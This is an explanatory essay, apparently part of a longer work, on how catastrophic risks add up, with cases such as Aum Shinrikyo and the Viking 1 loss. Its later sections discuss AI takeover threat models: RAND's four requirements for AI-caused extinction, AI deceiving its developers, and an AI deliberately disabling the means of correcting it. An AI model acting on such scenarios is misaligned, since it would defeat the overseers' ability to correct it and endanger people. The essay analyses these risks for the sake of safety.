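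The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are very uncertain. Writing five papers on genetics doesn't enable anybody to end civilisation, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. No data support the value of *P*. If the true figure is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the 39 years become 3,900. The model also assumes that the first attempt always succeeds, and that *E* and *P* stay the same for as long as civilisation lasts, which makes civilisation's eventual end certain.

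Sotos describes his results as the best case for a given average *P*, because in reality the chances will vary. This is true if we know that people differ from one another. If one person in a group of a million is certain to act and the others never will, the average is the same as if each had a one-in-a-million chance, but catastrophe is certain. The claim is false if we are unsure about something that affects everybody, such as whether the weapon works. That uncertainty makes survival more likely, as in the example of the possible dud.

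He generalises an earlier model by Cooper, which continued past the first attack. In that model, each of 10 billion people had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a disease that killed about half the population. That implies about a thousand attacks in the first year, yet humanity took 8,000 years on average to die out, probably because a smaller population contains fewer attackers and has time to grow back between attacks. The risk to civilisation can therefore add up much faster than the risk to the species.

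### One mistaken person among many

Even people with good intentions can cause this problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants what is best for the world but relies on their own estimate of whether the action would do good. If the action would do harm, it still happens if just one member overestimates its value by enough. This becomes more likely as the group gets larger.

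In their model, each person's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one person thinks so and goes ahead is about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 82% for ten.

In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

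The curse depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all ten people make the same error, perhaps because they have read the same mistaken paper, the chance that somebody acts is still only 16%. The curse is much easier to fix than the apocalyptic residual, because these people want to get the answer right. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they discuss the decision, take a vote, or act only if the benefits look large enough to allow for the curse. If five people hold a majority vote and respect the result, the chance of the harmful action falls from 58% to 3%. Voting doesn't work if one of them refuses to accept the result, or if they don't know about each other.

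The same mathematics applies when a good action needs everyone's agreement, because one person who underestimates its benefits can block it, as any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. Requiring everyone's consent to a dangerous experiment would therefore prevent nearly all mistaken experiments, but also many worthwhile ones.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may count against their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A reply called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues say that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. Even a record of mostly good results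 is weak evidence about actions that could cause a catastrophe, because one very bad result could outweigh all the good ones.

### Can later inventions close earlier dangers?

In the simplest version of the urn, each ball keeps its colour. Critics object that one invention can change how dangerous another is. Cheap vaccines could make an engineered disease much less dangerous, and a technology that would be a black ball today might be harmless if its antidote already existed. Bostrom allows for this when he writes that vulnerabilities can open and close, although he thinks some, possibly including nuclear weapons, may have no technological remedy.

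Even if every danger had an antidote, we would not necessarily be safe, because a danger may be discovered before its antidote. If the two arrive in random order, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming first. With ten such pairs, the chance that every antidote arrives before its danger is 1 in 1,024. Some dangers will therefore almost certainly exist for a time without an antidote, and the cumulative risk depends on how long each gap lasts and how likely somebody is to use the technology in the meantime. A danger with a 1% yearly risk carries a total risk of about 10% if the antidote takes ten years to develop, but 1% if it takes one year.

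Sotos replies that new dangers may keep replacing old ones. If there are a million possible attacks and each takes a year to counter, civilisation could be exposed for a million years even though each danger is brief. He adds that a vaccine protects nobody until people have made it, distributed it and decided to use it. Nielsen accepts that societies have usually fixed problems as they arose, and expects this to keep working in the short term, but he worries that superhuman AI could produce dangers faster than institutions can respond.

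Removing dangers one at a time therefore brings lasting safety only if new ones become rarer, milder or quicker to remove. Reducing the number of people who want to cause harm would also help. The astronomer Ćirković proposes shrinking this group, the "apocalyptic residual", through deradicalisation, and working out in advance which technologies are dangerous. In Sotos's formula, halving the chance that each person acts does as much good as halving the number of people who are able to.

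### Can the risk fall for good?

Toby Ord is relatively hopeful about the long run. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but he thinks this dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", could be temporary. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes Ord's comparison of humanity to a young person whose power has outgrown her wisdom. In Ord's view, humanity could bring the risk down and keep it down if it acquires virtues such as patience, prudence and unity.

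Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. He complains that Ord says little about why humanity would become so much wiser or how this would make it safe. A united humanity, for example, would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population does now, but only about six times as many as India or China. Even if the risk fell twentyfold, from 20% per century to 1%, humanity would have only an even chance of lasting another 7,000 years.

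The total risk also depends on how long the danger lasts. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving to live a long life, while the second has almost none. If humanity faces a 20% risk per century, it has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty.

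Surviving for a very long time requires the average risk to be extremely low. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers a future of a billion years. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century. For a 50% chance, it would have to average about 1 in 14 million per century.

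Thorstad sets this very high bar because he is replying to people who think preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. Someone who mainly wants to know whether we can avoid catastrophe over the next few centuries can set a much lower one. For her, a fall in risk from 20% per century to 1% would be an enormous success.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason why the risk might fall. As people get richer, an extra pound of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so they become willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Early on, new technology raises the risk, and people accept this in return for growth. Later, spending on safety rises fast enough to reduce the risk.

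The outcome depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly enough, the yearly risk eventually shrinks by a steady percentage each year, so the total risk over all years is finite and humanity may survive. In the borderline case, the yearly risk falls roughly as 1 divided by the number of years, like the middle row of the table, which is too slow to keep the total finite. If consumption loses its value more slowly still, the yearly risk levels off above zero. Survival also requires that a society can lower the risk by keeping consumption fixed and spending all its growth on safety.

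In their main example, which uses standard economic estimates where these exist, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall around 2049. The chance of never having an existential catastrophe is about 65%. (They leave out natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but cite an estimate that these have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year.)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress often makes survival more likely, because it shortens the time spent in dangerous stages. Stopping progress for good would leave the risk at its current level forever, which makes catastrophe certain. But the benefit of speed can be small. In their example, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. And if the danger lies in developing each technology rather than living with it, as when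 drawing balls from an urn, speed may make no difference, and stopping would be safest. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reply that stopping can bring perfect safety only if no risky technology exists already.

Thorstad criticised the first version of Aschenbrenner's model, from 2020, for treating consumption as the source of the danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. The 2024 version fixes this. He also objected that spending on safety can create new dangers. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

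His most serious objection is that these models assume that societies choose the best policy. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it, and politicians who face an election in a few years have little reason to fund safety in the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology grows. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk is finite, but if it speeds up too much, the total becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), faster growth similarly raises the risk of extinction in a world run by advanced AI that does nothing to reduce existential risks.

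## What it takes to cause a catastrophe

Sotos's formula assumes that anybody who tries to end civilisation succeeds at the first attempt. Step 4 of the argument, that some single act can bring about a catastrophe, also overlooks how hard it is to succeed. Most of an attacker's work comes before the final act. He has to raise money, find people he can trust, make or steal what he needs, keep all of this secret and then carry out the attack correctly. If any of these steps fails, the attack fails, so an attack is also a weakest-link system.

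### The attacker's chain

As with the machine of 1,000 parts, the chances multiply. An attack with ten independent steps that each have an 80% chance of success works about 11% of the time. For an even chance, the attacker needs about 93% at every step. The IRA had to be lucky only once, but that meant being lucky at every step of one attack, and at Brighton every step worked except the last.

An attacker who fails at a step can often try again, unless the failure gives him away. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *s*, and each failed try gets him caught with probability *c*. His chance of eventually completing the step is then

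*s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*)

The table shows his chance of completing ten such steps.

| Chance of capture after each failed try | Steps that work 80% of the time | Steps that work 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 31% | 1 in 59,000 |
| 100% | 11% | 1 in 10 million |

If nobody is watching, the attacker eventually succeeds, however hard the steps are. But hard steps take many tries, so even a 10% chance of capture after each failure usually stops him. The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, but an attacker who fails because he doesn't understand what he is doing will probably fail the same way next time.

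### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, one of Bostrom's examples, had far more money, people and time than most groups that want to kill on a huge scale. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes with the help of former leaders, some of them on death row.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. One of its leaders estimated its wealth at about $1.5 billion. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

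As far as anyone knows, the cult's biological programme hurt nobody. In 1990 members drove trucks around Tokyo and two American naval bases, spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin. One member had fallen into a vat of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax, with no better results. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous organism in either case. He calls the failure "over determined" because, if the cult had overcome the obstacle that stopped it, it would probably have failed at several others. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

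The cult had years to try again because the police paid little attention. Neighbours complained about a foul smell during the anthrax attempt, and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's last attack in 1995. In the table's terms, the chance of capture after a failed attempt was low. Trying again still didn't help, probably because the attempts shared a basic flaw.

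But even light policing disrupted the cult's work. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know about. It shelved its programmes several times after such scares, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the website of CNAS, the think tank that published the study. The cult also had trouble judging its progress, because its leaders exaggerated their results to please Asahara.

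Its chemical programme did work. The cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people and making thousands ill. The programme was capable of more than the subway attack suggested, according to an extract from the study on the law and national security website Lawfare. But the attack finally brought a full police response, and the resulting arrests ended the cult's weapons work.

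Aum, a rich organisation with thousands of members, killed 20 people, a terrible crime but nowhere near a catastrophe. This is good evidence that wanting a catastrophe and having money aren't enough to cause one, but weak evidence about whether the next group would fail. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a single failed attempt can't rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate below 95%. Bleek knows of only one other case of someone outside a government trying to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. He also blames Aum's failure on bungling as much as on the difficulty of the task. Danzig compares the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

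### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

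They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everybody or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought engineered diseases could kill an even larger share, but an AI would also have to deal with communities that cut themselves off.

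Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get factories to produce that much without any government stopping it.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction, and thinks it would fail without any one of them:

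1. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep running without people, since it would need to finish the job after society had collapsed.

He considers it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive. He concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but possible, and that it couldn't happen by accident in any of the scenarios.

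This is reassuring about extinction but not about mass death. The disease that leaves 800,000 survivors kills more than eight billion people. An AI that killed a billion people wouldn't need to find isolated communities, keep running without human help or have extinction as its goal, so at least two of Vermeer's four requirements don't apply to a catastrophe on that scale. The Sociable's summary of the study, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present but could cause considerable devastation with enough access and authority. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, finds it unclear whether nuclear war or pandemics could plausibly cause extinction, but concludes that the harm they could do is reason enough to prevent them.

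Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study overestimates how hard the task is. An AI that had taken control of the world could make some people kill others, as governments have done in many genocides, and would not need to hurry or hide. This is a good reply to the claim that isolated survivors would defeat the AI, since an AI with centuries to spare could look for them. But the objection assumes that the AI has already taken control of the world, which is itself difficult because it takes many steps and people can notice and resist along the way.

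If an AI took control permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that this could happen without an initial disaster, if people handed over decisions bit by bit until they had no realistic way to take them back. Scattered survivors and stores of food would offer no protection against that.

### Does AI remove the obstacles?

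AI could make the chain of steps to a catastrophe easier for an attacker to complete by supplying knowledge he lacks. It could also do work that now takes a team, leaving fewer people who might make mistakes or go to the police. In September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic said that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which reported on their warning, lists easier access to biological and chemical weapons as one of the two main worries, alongside people losing control of AI.

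RAND has also run exercises on a "viral uplift" scenario, where "uplift" means the help AI gives someone trying to make a weapon. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercises led to proposals for better disease surveillance, early warning and intelligence work. Expert warnings and exercises can help people decide what to prepare for, but they don't measure how much AI improves an attacker's chances.

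AI could make an attack with many steps much more likely to succeed. An attack with ten steps that each work 20% of the time succeeds about once in 10 million attempts. If AI raised every step to 50%, the attack would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, almost 10,000 times as often. But if AI made nine of the steps certain and left the tenth at 1%, the attack could not succeed more than 1% of the time. The increase in risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with the hardest step, as well as on how many of the others it makes easy.

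Practical skill seems to have been the hardest part of Aum's biological programme. Danzig said at the launch of his study that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", which the cult's virologist didn't have. For its chemical weapons, following a recipe was enough. An AI that only gives written advice would help most with work that can be done from a recipe. Experiments with real people are needed to find out how far good advice can replace laboratory experience, and the answer may change as AI gets better at teaching, spotting mistakes and operating equipment.

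### Layers of defence

A defender doesn't have to stop an attack at any particular step. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention keeps a disaster from starting. Response keeps it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone, for example because some people live in remote places or have years of stored food.

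Let *c* now be the chance that a danger gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. The chance of extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

As with the four survival stories, every layer has to fail for humanity to go extinct. If *c* and *g* are 10% each and *e* is 1%, the chance of extinction is *c* × *g* × *e*, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of a global catastrophe is *c* × *g*, or 1%, because resilience comes into play only afterwards, which leaves one fewer layer to prevent billions of deaths.

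The formula also helps guide spending. Halving any of the three numbers halves the chance of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend working on whichever is easiest to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, nobody can stop the damage from becoming global, so *g* is close to 100% and hard to reduce. Looking for asteroids early and securing food supplies makes more sense. With most dangers, the first improvements to a layer are the cheapest, so a large enough budget should cover all three.

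*No Place to Hide?* examined which parts of the world could best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and several other disasters, and found none that could withstand them all. Australia did well against the widest range, but it depends on international trade.

Multiplying the three numbers is valid even if the layers are connected, provided that *g* and *e* take account of what has already gone wrong. The mistake is to estimate each layer on an ordinary day and assume that it will work just as well in a disaster. Suppose four independent barriers each fail 10% of the time. All four fail together once in 10,000 times. Now add a 1% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats all four at once. The total becomes

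0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.01%

which is about 100 times as high. A fifth barrier with the same weakness would reduce this only to 1.001%. Halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to about 0.5%.

The deadliest accident in aviation history shows how an event can disable a safeguard somewhere else. In 1977 a terrorist attack closed an airport in the Canary Islands, and airlines diverted their planes to nearby Tenerife. That airport became so crowded that planes had to taxi along the runway instead of using a separate route, and two of them collided. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue from this case that one global catastrophe could leave humanity exposed to another, even if it would have survived either alone. They also give the example of a plan for power cuts that is stored only on a computer.

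AI could become a common cause in the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that essential institutions may fail together if they rely on the same AI models. A flaw in a model used by a hospital, a power company and a government department could disable all three on the same day, so they would not be fully separate safeguards.

### When extra guards make things worse

Adding barriers can also weaken existing ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. Every extra guard is another person who might be working for the terrorists. Guards may make less effort when they expect their colleagues to deal with problems. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

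Bunn (2004) shows in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the effect of reduced effort depends on how quickly effort falls as guards are added. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and every additional guard lowers each guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with versions in which every additional guard lowers that chance by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, assuming the guards act independently.

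| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% of current value | Each loses 5% of current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version implies that six guards are useless. Bunn finds this hard to believe because so many facilities employ large forces, but nobody had published data on which version was closest to the truth. Bunn also gives reasons why each guard might do better in a larger force. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if there were more of them.

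A traitor is harder to deal with, because he is a common cause of failure. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor is 5% among five guards and 18% among twenty. But a single traitor matters much less among twenty, and a larger force can make sure nobody is ever alone in a critical place. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a general security system with more and more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the one about a shared failure.

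Sagan's argument therefore supports checking how an extra layer affects the others, rather than having fewer layers. Bunn suggests doing this with mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already carry out using equipment similar to laser tag gear. These tests may underestimate laziness because the guards know when they are being tested.

### The intruder's dilemma

An attacker needs only one bug to get into a computer network. But Bejtlich (2009) argues in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that the position reverses once the attacker is inside, because the defender then has to notice only one sign of him to start fighting back. The attacker therefore has to hide every trace.

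The arithmetic is the same as for cumulative risk. If each of the intruder's actions has an independent 5% chance of attracting attention, the chance that somebody notices at least one of 50 actions is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Bejtlich adds that the more systems an intruder breaks into, the more likely somebody is to notice. This is encouraging, since a catastrophic attack will usually require a lot of activity.

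It works only if somebody is looking in the right places, and Bejtlich admits that security teams often can't, because other departments own the computers. Somebody also has to act on the sign. Aum's neighbours noticed the smell and the police had the samples, but the cult stayed free for almost two more years and carried out both of its sarin attacks in that time.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor puts the same idea in economic terms. He argues that defenders are winning as long as finding and using a weakness without getting caught costs more than the attacker would gain. A system can therefore have weaknesses and still be secure in practice. Defenders can raise the attacker's costs by dividing a system into compartments, so that an attack requires several weaknesses instead of one, and by watching for intruders, which forces attackers to devote time and skill to staying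 hidden. They can reduce the attacker's gain by storing passwords only in a scrambled form. In Anderson's example, Paddy would still find his bug each year, but it might no longer be enough to get him the list of informers.

Gaynor warns that defenders who underestimate their opponent will set the price too low. His account also fits thieves better than people like Asahara, who wasn't trying to make a profit. If somebody values the end of the world more than everything he owns, no price will put him off, but a high price can still stop him because he may not be able to pay it.

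### Where these replies fail

All of this assumes that the attacker has to complete many steps and that somebody can interrupt him. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would remove most of the steps before the attack, and a contagious disease removes most of the steps after it. None of the substances that Aum released spreads from person to person, so the cult would have had to deliver a dose to every victim. With a contagious disease, one release could start a pandemic, because the people who catch it spread it without meaning to.

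Time then matters more than the number of layers. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about 1,000 in a month, a million in two months and a billion in three. A response that begins a month late faces 1,000 times as many cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a danger that grows in stages gives people a chance to respond, unlike an asteroid, but that a disease with a long delay before symptoms can spread widely before anyone notices it. Such a disease might still leave survivors in isolated places, so an attacker who can cause mass death with one release can't necessarily cause extinction with it.

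An intelligent opponent can also make independent barriers much less useful. Suppose four barriers are each down on a random 10% of days. An attacker who picks a random day and has to pass all four at once has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If he can instead get past one barrier, hide, and wait for the next to go down, he needs only about 40 days on average to pass all four. With a 5% chance of discovery each day, he has only a 13% chance of staying hidden for 40 days, so the barriers still help, but mainly by giving the defender time to find him. The defender is worse off if the barriers share a weakness, because an attacker who knew how to trigger it could defeat all four every time.

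Detecting a harm doesn't help if it is over before anyone can react. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite research on sudden jumps in share prices, which trading programs can cause faster than a person can intervene. They add that what counts as fast depends on the defender, because better technology and institutions can speed up the response.

Step 4 is most plausible when other people have already done the preparation and only one act remains. A nuclear-armed leader can start a war with one order because thousands of people have spent decades building the missiles and training crews to obey. A false alarm could also start a war that nobody wanted. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this leverage, and think it is most common in systems that people have designed to concentrate power. Officers may still refuse the order, or equipment may fail. RAND's analysis suggests that the war would not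 kill everyone, but it could kill a large part of humanity. If a government gave an AI control of such weapons, the AI would meet the second of Vermeer's four requirements without any effort of its own.

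## Failures that leave no second try

Most engineering becomes safe the way airliners did, by people learning from failures and changing the design. Step 3 of the argument, that one failure is enough for catastrophe, is true only if the failure is irreversible, meaning that no correction or second attempt is possible afterward.

Suppose a new machine has a 50% chance of working the first time, and each failure teaches its builders enough to halve the chance of failing again. The chance that the first three attempts all fail is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125, or 1.6%, so builders who can try three times will almost certainly get a working machine. If the first failure would kill them, the same builders with the same machine have only a 50% chance.

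### Gambler's ruin

How much a person can afford to lose matters even when the odds are good. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each bet, and a win pays as much as she staked. If she starts with £10 and keeps staking £1 at a time, the chance that she ever loses everything is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or 1.7%. If she starts with £1, the chance is 67%.

If she stakes all her money on every bet, she is certain to lose it eventually. Her chance of still having any after ten bets is 0.6¹⁰, or about 1 in 165. Yet this strategy also makes the most money on average. If she wins all ten bets, she has 1,024 times her starting money, which raises the average to about six times her starting money.

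Mathematicians call this problem gambler's ruin. A gambler with £10 can lose £1 and keep playing, but the same loss ends the game for someone who has only £1. Stored food and remote settlements help a society as a larger starting sum helps the gambler, by letting it survive a loss.

### One try at superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people will get only one try at safely building an AI much smarter than themselves. He argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that at some point an AI will be capable enough to kill everyone if it has the wrong goals. The methods for giving it the right goals must work the first time anyone runs such a system, he says, because nobody will be left to correct a mistake. He calls this the "first critical try".

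This argument holds even if nobody demands a guarantee of safety. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could do the work needed to prevent a later disaster. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle. With unlimited retries, people would learn within a century which ideas work. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

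Developers can't train a dangerous AI by letting it kill people and then correcting it. They have to develop their methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, then rely on those methods with systems that could. Yudkowsky expects new problems to appear between those two stages. One is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, which is only a guess from ignorance, around half of the others will appear only after it. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to predict those problems, reproduce them in weak systems and find solutions that still work in strong ones.

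Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish between "Before", when no AI could kill everyone, and "After", when one could. The solution has to work After, but all the experiments happen Before. They think the task combines the difficulties of launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor and securing a computer against attackers.

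Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) replies to people who think gradual progress will give them many tries at artificial superintelligence (ASI). A country can lose some battles and still win a war, but it may not get to fight the war again. France spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts based on the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders thought possible, and France fell within weeks. France was freed four years later only because its allies were still fighting, and humanity has no allies to rescue it from ASI in the same way.

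He also argues that we can't find out whether somebody is trustworthy with a billion dollars by lending him ten dollars. Even a thief might return that, because he can see that it isn't worth stealing.

### How Viking 1 went silent

One way to get more than one try is to build something that people can correct later. Yudkowsky's first example is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which touched down on Mars in July 1976. Engineers could reprogram it by radio from Earth, and it was still working six years later.

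*Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes how engineers lost the Viking 1 lander. By January 1982, three of its four batteries were losing capacity. Engineers tried to restore them by discharging them deeply, but the improvement didn't last. After consulting battery experts, they wrote a new routine that would discharge the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time. They transmitted it on 19 November 1982 and received no signal from the lander at the next scheduled time.

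At first the engineers suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. They soon realised that they had stored the new routine in the computer memory that held the directions for pointing the main antenna. The lander was now steering its antenna by numbers meant for its batteries, so the antenna faced Earth only by chance, at certain times on certain days. The attempt to fix the batteries had cut off the engineers' only means of making further repairs.

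The lander originally had two working radio receivers. One could take commands through a second antenna that didn't need precise aiming, but that receiver had already failed. In January 1982 engineers had also installed a program that would make the lander transmit on its own if it heard nothing from Earth for about two months. This backup also used the main antenna, so it depended on the same pointing directions. Overwriting them was a common-cause failure that disabled sending, receiving and the backup together.

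The engineers spent four months trying to regain contact. They used an old simulation of the lander to calculate where its antenna was pointing, and transmitted at high power, hoping it would pick up a signal from the side. One recovery plan needed 30 commands every 20 minutes, more than operators could send by hand, so the engineers wrote software to send them. They told the lander to restart its computer, switch to a spare transmitter and move its antenna to the end of its range to reset its position. None of this worked. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, announced in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) that it would listen on 5 May, when the backup program was due to transmit, and would tell the lander a week later to switch to different transmitter parts, but nobody heard from the lander again.

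(Yudkowsky writes that the antenna stopped pointing at the Viking orbiter, but NASA had switched the orbiter off in 1980, and the antenna had been pointing at Earth. He and NASA's website also give the date of the fatal command as 11 November.)

Yudkowsky compares the radio link to the wings of an aeroplane, which keep it in the air without making it weightless. The link likewise left Mars too far away for anyone to go and fix the lander. This is right, but the link was still useful for six years. The same mistake would probably have been repairable if the first receiver had still worked, or if the computer had been programmed not to overwrite its pointing directions.

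Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a similar approach to AI. Even if nobody can reliably build an AI with the right goals, developers may be able to catch one with the wrong goals and fix it. The Viking case suggests that developers should check whether a single mistake could disable the means of catching it. Unlike the Viking engineers, they also have to consider that an AI might disable those means on purpose.

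### Mars Observer and its successors

Yudkowsky's second example is Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992. Its propulsion system came from an Earth-orbiting satellite and was not designed to wait months in space before pressurisation, according to Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures Views of Mars from NASA's Mars Observer* (2023). According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, the team originally planned to pressurise the fuel tanks five days after launch. They put this off until the probe had almost reached Mars, 11 months later. In August 1993, controllers turned off the transmitter to protect it from the shock of pressurisation and never regained contact.

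The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the investigators considered 60 possible explanations but found "no smoking gun". They thought oxidiser had most likely leaked past some valves during the journey and met fuel in the tubing, which burst. The leak would have set the spacecraft spinning. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer*, the spin would have triggered an emergency mode, which interrupted the commands for turning the transmitter back on. Without data from the moment of failure, NASA could learn less from the loss.

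These failures were irreversible for the probes, but NASA went on exploring Mars. But a second try doesn't ensure success. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter to a navigation error in September 1999, when Mars Polar Lander was already on its way. NASA asked the investigators to look for anything that could help the second probe land safely, and they reported about three weeks before the landing. NASA lost that probe too, probably because its engines shut down too early, a fault unrelated to navigation.

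### How much carries over from weaker AIs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and one of Yudkowsky's best-known critics, accepts much of his argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that AI could permanently take power from humanity. He also agrees that people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures, and that this may not work for alignment because companies can build valuable AI products without solving it. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments. He complains that Yudkowsky often switches between these two claims.

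Yudkowsky rejects the second claim too. *AGI Ruin* says that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information, and in his 2026 essay he insists the question is whether people will learn *enough*. The two men disagree mainly about how much of what developers learn from weak AIs will still be true of strong ones.

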